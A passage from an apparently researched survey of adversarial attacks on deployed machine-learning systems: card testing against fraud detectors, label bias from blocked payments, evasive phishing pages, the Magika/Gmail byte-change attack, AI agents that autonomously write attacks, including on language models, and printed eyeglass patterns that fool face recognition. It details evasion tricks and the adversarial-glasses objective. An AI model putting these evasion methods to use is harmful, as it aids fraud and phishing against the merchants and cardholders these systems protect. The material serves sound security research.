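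One experiment did test a production system. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the detector, which gave 35 of them (80%) a lower risk score than the original. This is good evidence that an attack computed on a surrogate can influence a real detector, but a lower score does not necessarily mean approval. If the system blocks everything above 0.90, a fraud whose score falls from 0.99 to 0.95 counts toward the 80% but is still blocked.

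None of the studies discussed here reports a criminal using a surrogate model or a reinforcement-learning program against a bank. In 2018, Carminati and colleagues wrote that banking malware might "someday" include techniques for evading fraud detectors. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters ignore a cardholder's habits before first using a stolen card, so careful mimicry seems uncommon, at least in card fraud.

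The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Even if a customer reports a well-disguised fraud, the bank learns the amount and time but not how the thief chose them.

The experiments can't fill this gap because they estimate only the evasion rate under their own assumptions, not how many such frauds criminals attempt.

Using real customers' data does not solve the problem either. Experts inspected the transfers to decide which were legitimate, and a thief who imitated a customer well enough might have fooled them. Those fraudulent transfers would then be labeled legitimate in the data, and the researchers would have trained their detectors to accept them.

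A bank could look for mimicry in the frauds that customers report. It could check whether the amounts stay just below each victim's personal limits more often than expected by chance, and whether they rise after the bank retrains its detector. A patient thief working by hand could leave the same pattern, so it would be evidence of mimicry but not evidence that the thief used machine learning.

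## Card testing and the missing outcomes of blocked payments

A criminal who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which ones still work, because some cards will have expired and cardholders will have canceled others. Card testing means trying many cards, often with tiny payments, to find the working ones. Some testers start from stolen numbers, while others guess numbers in rapid succession, which the payments industry calls enumeration. They then make purchases with the working cards or resell them. Researchers who simulate bank fraud can leave out the testing step by assuming that the stolen account works.

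Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, describes the method in *Protect yourself from card testing*. A script submits large numbers of cards to a merchant's website and records how the banks respond. Testers prefer saving a card on the site to paying with it, because the bank's check on a saved card doesn't usually appear on the cardholder's statement. When they do pay, they keep the amounts small so that cardholders are less likely to notice.

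### How tests look to a merchant, and how testers hide them

A merchant under attack typically notices a jump in declined payments. Another sign, according to J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?*, is many different cards per minute from the same internet address, device or small set of sessions. The names and email addresses may be nonsense. The merchant pays network fees on the attempts, and banks may start declining payments from its genuine customers because its decline rate looks suspicious. Stripe says that card testing can bankrupt a small merchant within hours.

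Blocking one IP address rarely stops an attack, since card testers can switch to another. They can also hide in a large retailer's traffic. Stripe gives the example of about 200 nearly identical requests, sent roughly 40 seconds apart from changing addresses. The test would take a little over two hours and barely affect the totals of a retailer that handles hundreds of thousands of payments.

Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes a slower version of card testing. Testers spread their attempts across merchants worldwide, so that no merchant receives enough to trigger its limits. Criminals may also wait before using the cards. When Visa analyzed card data from two criminal marketplaces, it linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier.

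### Stripe's payments model and Visa's totals

In May 2025, Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of payments. The model turns a payment, or a short sequence of payments, into a list of numbers, much as a face-recognition network turns a photograph into a template. Engineers trained the first version to fill in hidden parts of payment records, then trained it further so that similar payments produced similar numbers. The 200 near-identical requests therefore form a tight cluster, even though they arrive among a retailer's ordinary sales.

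Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, said in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the detection rate for card testing at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe's announcement describes a 64% increase, which is apparently the same improvement in relative terms (97/59 = 1.64).

This result is impressive if Stripe counted the attacks correctly, including those it missed. Card networks don't label card tests, so Stripe has to create its own labels. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that Stripe combines tests found to have succeeded with manual reviews and analyses of fraud patterns. Stripe first used the new model to flag likely tests, had experts check them, and trained an older detector on the corrected labels, which improved that detector considerably.

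But the count would omit any attack that neither the models nor the experts detected. If Stripe had identified 1,000 attacks and caught 970 of them, but had missed another 500 entirely, its true detection rate would be about 65%.

Stripe also has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells fraud detection. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* promotes custom models that catch at least 15% more fraud for early adopters.

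Visa also sells fraud services. In its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), Visa reports that it blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks in the second half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and that losses from enumeration fell 16%. It calls this "clear evidence" that its defenses are working.

### Why fraud labels mislead

Most fraud detectors learn from past payments that someone has labeled fraudulent or legitimate. When a company blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder complains, so the detector has no outcome to learn from. The company has only a suspicion that the payment was fraudulent, as Booking.com researchers Tax, de Vries and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021).

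A missed fraud usually gets its label when the cardholder notices it and disputes the payment. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days. Payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

Some disputes are false. A cardholder may fail to recognize a purchase, or deny making it to get the money back, and the company then records a legitimate payment as fraud. Companies also commonly record fraud as legitimate. For example, a card test that only saves the card leaves the cardholder nothing to dispute. Stripe advises merchants to refund suspicious payments before cardholders complain, which prevents a dispute but also removes the fraud label unless someone records the reason for the refund.

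Sands said about 47% of businesses consider "friendly fraud" more harmful than stolen cards. She uses the term broadly, to include customers who abuse free trials or refunds, and much of this abuse never leads to a dispute.

### How blocking spoils the next model

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat described how engineers retrained a model after a year, using the same features and algorithm. The new model performed much worse. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second one trained on data from which most of the recognizable fraud was missing. Manapat accepted that fraudsters adapt, but said this was not the reason for such a large decline.

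Suppose 1,000 payments come from buyers whose location doesn't match the card's country, and 700 of the payments are fraudulent. The first model blocks 900 payments, including 695 of the fraudulent ones. It approves the other 100, mostly from familiar customers who are traveling, and five of these turn out to be fraudulent.

| Data used to train the next model | Apparent fraud rate for mismatched payments |
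|---|---|
| True outcomes of all 1,000 (unavailable in practice) | 70% |
| Approved payments only | 5% |
| All 1,000, with every blocked payment labeled as fraud | 90.5% |

A model trained only on approved payments would learn to treat a mismatch as nearly harmless. If it replaced the first model, it would start approving the kind of fraud the first one blocked.

Labeling every blocked payment as fraud avoids that mistake, but it trains the new model on data that marks 205 genuine customers as fraudsters. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this as a problem of noisy labels that continues over time, because each model's false alarms become training data for later ones.

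### Letting a random sample through

A company can recover the missing outcomes by approving a few of the payments it would have blocked, chosen at random. Suppose its detector would block 10,000 payments in a month. The company lets a random 1% through, waits for disputes, and finds that 40 of those 100 payments were fraudulent. It can then estimate that about 40% of the 10,000, or 4,000, were frauds. The 95% margin of error on the percentage is

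1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points either way, so the number of frauds was probably between 3,000 and 5,000. The other 6,000 or so payments were legitimate.

The company can now estimate its detection rate too. If cardholders eventually report 1,000 frauds among the payments that the detector approved, the detector caught about 4,000 of 5,000 frauds, or 80%. The ends of the range give detection rates of 75% and 83%.

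When the company retrains its model, it gives each of the 100 payments a weight of 100, so that they represent all 10,000. This would largely correct the fraud rate in the example of the mismatched payments. A 1% sample of the 900 blocked payments would contain nine, of which about seven would be fraudulent. Giving each of the nine a weight of 100 and adding the 100 approved payments produces a fraud rate of 705/1,000, or 70.5%, close to the true 70%.

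As with the imaginary bank's alerts, most blocks can be mistakes because fraud is rare. Stripe says in its engineering post *How we built it* that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that its detector, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Per million payments, that is about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments, so about half of Radar's blocks would be mistakes even if it caught every fraud.

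### What the sample costs

In the example, the company knowingly lets through 40 frauds of $100 each, at a cost of $4,000. Sampling 4% instead of 1% would narrow the estimate to between about 3,500 and 4,500 frauds but raise the cost to $16,000. The company also gains 60 legitimate sales that it would otherwise have refused, or 240 with the larger sample. But merchants usually bear the loss from disputed purchases, and cardholders have to notice and report them, so some of the burden falls on people who may not have agreed to the experiment.

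Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for deliberate losses and spending most of it on payments that barely exceed the blocking threshold, where the detector is least certain. A company might approve 30% of these but only one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores. Each approved payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of approval. Approving so few high-scoring payments saves money but can make the estimates unstable, since one payment may count as 10,000. At Stripe, estimates over a rolling 90-day period jumped whenever a heavily weighted payment entered or left the period.

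Other companies may prefer to have investigators call cardholders about blocked payments, though *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* notes that choosing which payments to check entirely at random is impractical in any working system. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, recommends a compromise in which a claim's chance of investigation is proportional to its estimated probability of fraud.

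Stripe sometimes asks a buyer to confirm a suspicious payment with the bank. Most genuine buyers complete this step and most fraudsters don't, according to Sands. The outcome is still an imperfect label for fraud, because a buyer who gives up may only be impatient.

### If attackers notice

An attacker can exploit a random 1% chance of approval by retrying. If the company makes a new random choice for every attempt, 69 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one approval, and 230 give a 90% chance. The company can prevent this by choosing once for each card or checkout session and applying that choice to every retry.

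Manapat recommends treating a whole session as one unit because one person's repeated attempts are not independent. That dependence makes the estimate less precise. If the 100 approved payments came from ten sessions of ten payments each, and four of those sessions were fraudulent, the estimate would still be 4,000 frauds, but the 95% range would widen to roughly 1,200 to 7,400.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes fraudsters who sacrifice some stolen cards to learn what a detector accepts. Approving some payments at random might slightly confuse them, because a payment might have succeeded by chance, which would teach them nothing about the detector. A card tester still benefits, because the approval confirms that the card works.

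### Telling an attack from a change in customers' behavior

Fraudsters change their methods when a company blocks them, which Tax and colleagues call adversarial drift. Genuine customers' behavior also changes, with the seasons or during a pandemic, which is natural drift. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual, as fraudsters do more of what works, although they occasionally retry old attacks. Natural drift can be sudden, for example after a business redesigns its checkout page.

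A successful sale and a card-testing script can both start suddenly, so timing alone does not reliably distinguish them. Examining which payments have changed helps more. A successful sale brings in many customers with their own cards and devices, and most of their payments go through. A card test usually involves many cards, few devices and many declines. Stripe checks whether higher risk scores are concentrated in one part of a merchant's traffic, such as payments from one region, and can then block more aggressively there without affecting other customers.

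A merchant that automatically retries failed payments too often can produce bursts of mostly failed payments that look like card testing. Improvements elsewhere in the system can also look like a change in criminals' behavior. For example, if a business gets better at stopping fraudsters at login, the mix of fraud that reaches its payment detector will change. Tax and colleagues list separating platform changes from new attacks as an open research problem.

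Some common performance measures can also mislead because they depend on how much fraud there is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If fraud doubles from one payment in 1,000 to two, the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent rises from 44% to 62%, although the detector has not improved. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore recommend monitoring the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate payments approved, neither of which changes just because fraud becomes more common.

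Both measures require labels. While labels are pending, Prati and de Faria count each payment as a fraction of a fraud equal to the model's estimated probability of fraud. For example, 100,000 payments with a probability of 0.1% each would count as 100 frauds. In their tests, this recovered the detection rate in some real settings but only partly corrected other measures.

The method depends on accurate probabilities, and a new kind of fraud can make them inaccurate. If 200 well-disguised frauds also receive a probability of 0.1%, they add only 0.2 to the estimate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that estimates made without labels typically overstate a model's performance when fraud patterns change. A company without labels can detect changes in the payments, but a thief who imitates a customer closely enough, as in the simulated bank attacks, may cause no visible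 change.

### Why recorded fraud can fall

Suppose cardholders reported 1,000 frauds among the payments a company approved in January, but only 600 among those it approved in June. The table lists four possible explanations.

| | Frauds attempted | Blocked | Missed | Missed and reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **June, if defenses improved** | 5,000 | 4,400 | 600 | 600 |
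| **June, if criminals tried less often** | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 600 |
| **June, if criminals evaded detection better** | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 600 |
| **June, if reports are late** | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Better evasion can reduce recorded fraud if cardholders also fail to notice it, as when criminals switch from small payments to saving cards.

The company can test for late reports by comparing how many it had received about each month after the same length of time. If it had also received only 600 about January at that point, the apparent improvement probably comes from the delay. Letting a random sample of blocked payments through would help show whether the detector was blocking more fraud or less. But the number of blocked frauds falls both when criminals try less often and when they evade detection better. To tell which had happened, the company would also have to investigate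 a random sample of approved payments.

Outcomes take time to arrive, so even a random sample describes fraud in the past. Deng uses the assumed limit on how fast fraud changes to account for the age of the evidence. Suppose a bank wants fraud to stay below 1% of automatically approved payments and assumes that the rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day. If its evidence is 60 days old, the rate could have risen by 0.6 points since then, so the bank would need to show that the earlier rate was below 0.4%. In Deng's experiments, too few checks delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the analysts' total workload.

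Sands said that the dispute rate for businesses using Stripe had fallen 17% in a year while e-commerce fraud across the industry rose by about 15%. Better detection could explain the difference, but so could more payments being refunded before cardholders disputed them.

Visa's figures are somewhat stronger evidence because blocked attacks rose while losses fell. However, if the two criminal marketplaces that Visa analyzed are typical, many losses in late 2025 came from cards tested in 2024 or earlier, and criminals may not use the cards they tested in late 2025 until late 2026. Visa calls fraud losses a lagging indicator. It also reports that criminals are turning to scams that persuade cardholders to authorize payments themselves, and losses from those scams would not count as enumeration.

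## A search for adversarial examples in a phishing detector's logs

Phishing pages steal passwords and card numbers by imitating the login page of a bank or another company. Security companies use machine learning to detect these pages, so phishers have a reason to fool the models. The simulated attacks on bank fraud detectors did not show whether real criminals compute their attacks or guess. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence in the logs of a commercial phishing detector.

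### How the search worked

The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page. For example, one tries to match the logo to a company, and another looks for password fields. The system then scores how likely the page is to be phishing. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts, whose decisions help improve the models.

In July 2022, the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers limited their search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain for these domains. Two researchers independently checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped after finding 100 candidates, having reviewed about 4,600 pages.

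The discarded pages had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or background missing from its training data. The 100 candidates were about 2% of the pages reviewed. Because the review covered only uncertain pages, this figure does not estimate how many phishing pages try to evade detection.

### What the 100 pages did

| Change | Number of pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
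| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several changes. Blurring, cropping and stretching interfere with software that reads text in images, so the detector may not recognize the name of the company the page imitates. Misspellings such as "Passwrd" can hide words that would identify a login form.

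Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradients. Phishers have used tricks against text-reading software for decades, and the tricks still work without any calculation. Attackers also get little information from this detector to calculate with, because to see its decision they would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the phishing page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. The researchers reasoned that an attacker would choose the easier tricks.

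In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) estimated how little effort it can take to evade a phishing detector. They trained four kinds of models on 30 features of phishing and legitimate websites, then scored each change a phisher might make by the effort it requires. Altering a link or a security certificate scored 1 or 2 points, where one point represents something a phisher could do within a day. Making a domain look older or busier scored 4 or 8, because it takes weeks or months.

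At least half of the phishing pages that each model had detected could evade it with changes costing 2 points or less. Switching to a more complex model did not raise this median cost, because the same few low-cost changes kept working. But the researchers used a program that checked the model's decision after each change it tried, and a phisher without that access might not find the lowest-cost change. The data also came from an old benchmark, so the result is better evidence for the general argument about cost than for how current detectors perform.

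### What the search could have missed

The researchers reviewed only pages with uncertain scores, so their search was more likely to find clumsy attacks than skillful ones. Suppose the detector blocks pages that score above 0.9, allows those below 0.1, and sends the rest to analysts. If a phishing page originally scores 0.95, a partly successful alteration might lower its score to 0.5, which would send it to an analyst. A better alteration might lower the score to 0.05, and the detector would allow the page without review.

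Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, examined some of the pages such a search leaves out. They ran detectors from published research on about 451,000 real phishing pages, then reviewed 6,000 that the detectors had missed, 1,000 from each of six detectors.

Most of the changes they found were simple. One of the detectors, Phishpedia, compares the logo on a page with a list of genuine logos. Of the 1,000 pages it missed, 736 had a visibly different logo, no logo, or some other visible change that could have caused the miss. These included 194 pages with an outdated logo, which may mean only that the phisher had copied an old version of the site and the detector's list did not include the old logo.

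The other 264 pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. Ji and colleagues analyzed 206 of these more closely and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83, which they suggested could indicate adversarial manipulation. The evidence is weak, because a page the detector missed at this step would normally score below the threshold whether or not anyone had manipulated it. A large cluster between 0.80 and 0.83, with few pages just below that range, would be more suspicious. Even then, ordinary image compression might explain some of the small differences.

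It is also impossible to tell from a finished page how someone made it. A blurred logo could come from a calculation, from trial and error, or from enlarging a small picture, in which case the phisher may not have been trying to evade detection. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. They conclude that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it.

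Later accounts have sometimes stated the finding more strongly than the researchers did. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), for example, summarizes the study as showing that none of the suspicious pages used any existing adversarial attack.

Other researchers can check part of the work because Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of the 100 pages. The company could go further and use its own model to calculate which changes would lower a page's score most, then test whether the phisher's changes matched these more closely than accidental changes would. A close match would suggest that someone had optimized the page, but it would not prove that they had used a gradient, since a phisher who tried hundreds of versions and kept the best might produce a similar result.

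### Facebook's defenses and an evasion contest

Facebook's four layers of spam defense give attackers another reason to avoid computed attacks. Estimating a gradient from outside takes many queries, and the first layer screens for this kind of automated activity.

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, add that a single spam post earns very little, so spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them easier to catch. A patient spammer who imitated an ordinary user would be harder to detect, but the researchers expect this to be rare because it takes so much effort for so little money. Their argument is good, but it isn't based on a count of such spammers.

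The researchers also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages without changing how they looked to a visitor. An altered page evaded a detector if the detector scored it below 0.1. There were seven detectors, so the maximum was 70 evasions. Participants could submit as many versions as they liked, but ties went to the team that sent the detectors the fewest queries.

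Four teams achieved a perfect result. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries, an average of fewer than five for each pairing of the ten pages with the seven detectors. They relied on detailed knowledge of HTML, the code that describes a web page.

| Place | Queries | Day of final submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
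| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

Researchers often measure an attack's effort by its number of queries, but this leaves out human labor. The winning attack used the fewest queries, but its two-person team finished on day 42, while the third-place contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. If both winners worked throughout, they spent seven times as many person-days as the third-place contestant. The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, using many queries but little human labor.

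The 42 days are an upper limit on the winners' effort. They made their first submission on day 31 and finished within hours of the runner-up's last submission, because they had waited to see how few queries they needed to beat. The contest log does not record how much they worked in the meantime.

The contest is also weak evidence about whether real attackers would use gradients. The winners considered training a copy of the detectors but gave up the idea because it would have taken many queries and the rules rewarded using few. A criminal who could query a detector freely would not have this reason to avoid computed attacks. The winning pages also all scored below 0.1, so a real detector with the thresholds in the earlier example would have allowed them automatically, and a search of the pages it was uncertain about would have found none of them.

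### Incident databases and a survey of practitioners

Before examining the phishing logs, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and failures involving AI. In August 2022, it contained more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

These numbers would probably be low even if attacks were common. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that few incident databases cover AI security and that most rely on media articles instead of reports from affected organizations. A phishing page that gets past a filter is rarely news, and a journalist who did cover one might call it a scam and use neither search term.

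The database has since grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, according to March 2026 figures in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The added reports make it more useful for studying publicized failures, but it still misses attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed.

Surveys of practitioners can reveal incidents that never reached the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with AI. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of an AI system. When the researchers asked for details, only five described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four other security problems such as botnets, and nine gave no usable detail.

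Three of the five attacks were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, job applicants sent large numbers of applications to learn what worked. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally. In one much clearer case of poisoning, workers hired to label training data delayed or sabotaged the labeling because they felt threatened by automation.

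The survey shows that practitioners encounter attacks on machine learning, but it does not reliably measure how often. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, and 17% of the participants worked for organizations that were only starting to develop models. Participants could also report only what they had noticed. Elsewhere, one participant described users who tried different comments to find out what triggered a spam filter and shared the results with others. This resembles a manual evasion attack, but it was not among the five.

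Many participants had practical reasons for not worrying about evasion. Eleven said that attackers could not get access to the data they would need to alter, ten said that the attack did not apply to how they used AI, and seven doubted that anyone would want to try it. Some of these judgments may be right, since a model that sorts a company's internal documents is a less attractive target than a phishing detector. But only about 29% of all participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning.

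### Whether to test against the strongest attacker

In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the security company Sophos's AI team, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not its first priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, asked why the company should prioritize them when many common attacks already got past detectors. In his view, calculating an adversarial example was easier than building a tool that produced varied attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern. He predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

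Battista Biggio, who co-wrote the practitioner survey, replied that defenses are meant to make attacks harder. He said his work showed that some ways of building malware detectors are much less secure than others, and that he had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus system.

There is a good case for testing defenses against an attacker who knows everything about them. A defense that relies on attackers' ignorance may fail as soon as they learn how it works. Researchers have also been too optimistic about their own defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later studies have shown more than 30 peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples to be ineffective.

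An attack on Gmail shows that deployed systems can face powerful attackers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same version of the model that Gmail was using, so the researchers could calculate its gradients directly. They changed only bytes that did not affect how a file worked. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files in their tests of seven common formats.

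With Gmail's permission, the researchers then sent an altered malicious PDF to another account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. The demonstration used one file, which they had chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not recognize it, and they also had to get past Gmail's simpler file checks. But it shows that a computed attack can help defeat a whole system as well as a single model.

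Keeping the model private would have made the attack less reliable but would not have stopped it. Changing ten bytes worked only 35% of the time against a separately trained model with the same design, but the researchers raised the success rate again by training more substitute models. Google has since deployed a stronger defense, against which even an attacker with extensive resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

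Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers have very rarely used gradients to harm a deployed system. They tried to make Magika strong enough that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defenses, rather than impossible to fool. This seems a sensible standard for companies with limited budgets. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly recommend weighing an attack's likelihood and potential damage against the cost of preventing it.

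Published research offers companies limited help with that calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Most of the papers used images, and 5% used data on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

### Whether AI tools have made computed attacks cheaper

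Much of this evidence dates from 2022, when an attacker needed either expertise in machine learning or a suitable existing tool. AI agents can now do some of the attacker's work.

Carlini and colleagues measured an early version of this ability. They gave AI agents 75 implementations of defenses against adversarial examples and asked them to write attacks without human help. One agent broke 75% of the 24 versions that had been simplified for teaching, but only 13% of the 51 taken from real research code. The best result on the real code was 21%. These figures are from March 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then.

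A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The researchers gave the agents a library of earlier attacks and a program that scored each new one. The agents proposed, tested and improved algorithms without human involvement. The agents did much worse without the library, so they were mainly building on published ideas, many of which a criminal could also obtain.

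The algorithms attacked language models whose internals were fully accessible to the agents. A phisher facing a private detector does not have this access, and AI help with the mathematics does not provide it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) similarly argues that, against network intrusion detectors, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model remain more practical than gradient-based attacks.

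AI agents may matter more for their effect on the cost that Berlin considered decisive. If they can write software that produces many varied phishing pages, they could make large-scale evasion cheaper, with or without gradients. Criminals would have more reason to compute their changes to a page if companies first fixed the weaknesses that are easy to exploit, since blurring a logo would no longer be enough.

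## Eyeglasses and printed patterns that fool face recognition in the laboratory

A person in front of a camera controls only their own appearance, whereas a phisher chooses every pixel of a fake login page. Lighting, head angle and the camera also affect the image the software receives. For a decade, researchers have designed glasses, stickers, masks and face paint that fool face recognition despite these variables, mostly on systems the researchers run themselves.

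### How a pattern moves a template

A face-recognition system usually compares two templates *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity,

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the templates number by number and adding the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Templates that point in the same direction score 1, and templates at right angles score 0.

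Real templates contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a customer's stored template is (3, 4) and a new photograph of the same customer gives (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96, well above a threshold of 0.70. The same photograph scores only 0.28 against a second customer, whose template is (4, −3).

When the first customer puts on patterned glasses, the photograph gives (5, 0). The score against the customer's own template falls to 0.60, an effect researchers call dodging, and the score against the second customer's template rises to 0.80, which they call impersonation. Dodging is generally easier because it works with any template far enough from the wearer's own.

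### The 2016 eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) began this line of research. It describes attacks on two neural networks, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. These networks assigned a probability to each known person rather than comparing templates. A wearer dodged recognition if the network assigned the highest probability to someone else, and impersonated a target if it assigned the highest probability to that target.

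The researchers had full access to both networks, so they could compute gradients. In digital tests, they fooled a related network every time by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness levels, too little to notice. But printing and scanning a pattern altered its pixels by an average of 22.9 levels, which would have erased such small changes. They therefore used bold colors confined to eyeglass frames covering about 6% of the image.

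To impersonate a target *t*, they searched for the pattern *r* that minimized

Σ *L*(*x* + *r*, *t*) + κ₁ TV(*r*) + κ₂ NPS(*r*).

The sum covers a set of photographs *x* of the wearer, and *L* is small when the network assigns the target a high probability. For dodging, the first term is instead small when the network assigns the wearer a low probability. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms. Using many photographs and moving the frames slightly at each step kept the pattern from depending on a single pose.

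TV, or total variation, adds up the color differences between neighboring pixels:

TV(*r*) = Σ √((*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (*r*ᵢ,ⱼ − *r*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

Keeping total variation low makes the pattern smooth, which looks more natural and which cameras capture more accurately than abrupt changes. The non-printability score (NPS) penalizes colors that the printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's color and each color in a sample of printable colors. If the pixel matches one of them, that distance is zero, so the product is zero.

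Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about $0.22 each. The table's last column includes only photographs in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold that an operator might set to prevent accidental matches.

| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
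| Woman, 24 | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The younger man needed larger, more conspicuous frames to get his results against the smaller network. He never dodged it with the original frames, perhaps because he was the only person wearing glasses in its training photographs. Sharif and colleagues suggested that succeeding in one photograph out of six might be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. With the threshold, though, both impersonations that had succeeded in 16% of photographs failed in all of them, so more attempts might not have helped.

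They also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see, after training it to recognize ten people. All four impersonations succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries each. But the researchers drew these glasses onto digital photographs rather than printing them, so they avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is making the attack work with physical glasses.

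### Head angle, lighting and a different model

The 2016 wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same team tested the original method on four networks while the wearers moved their heads. On average, the wearers dodged recognition in 67% of video frames and impersonated their targets in 31%. The younger man could not dodge three of the four networks at all.

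A new method, which learned to produce patterns resembling real eyeglasses, raised these rates to 97% and about 70%. The impersonation figure overstates the method's success, because the researchers replaced targets that proved too difficult, trying up to four in one case.

The effect of head angle depended on the network. Turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against one design, while tilting it up or down by 10 degrees roughly tripled the odds against the other. Lighting mattered less once the researchers included it in the calculation. In light ranging from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, dodging worked in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. When the researchers left lighting out of the calculation, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

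Changing the model reduced the attack's success more. Of the frames that dodged recognition by one design, 44% to 52% also dodged the other, but only 20% to 28% transferred in the opposite direction. This matters most to an attacker who has to rely on a surrogate model.

### Masks, phone screens and commercial devices

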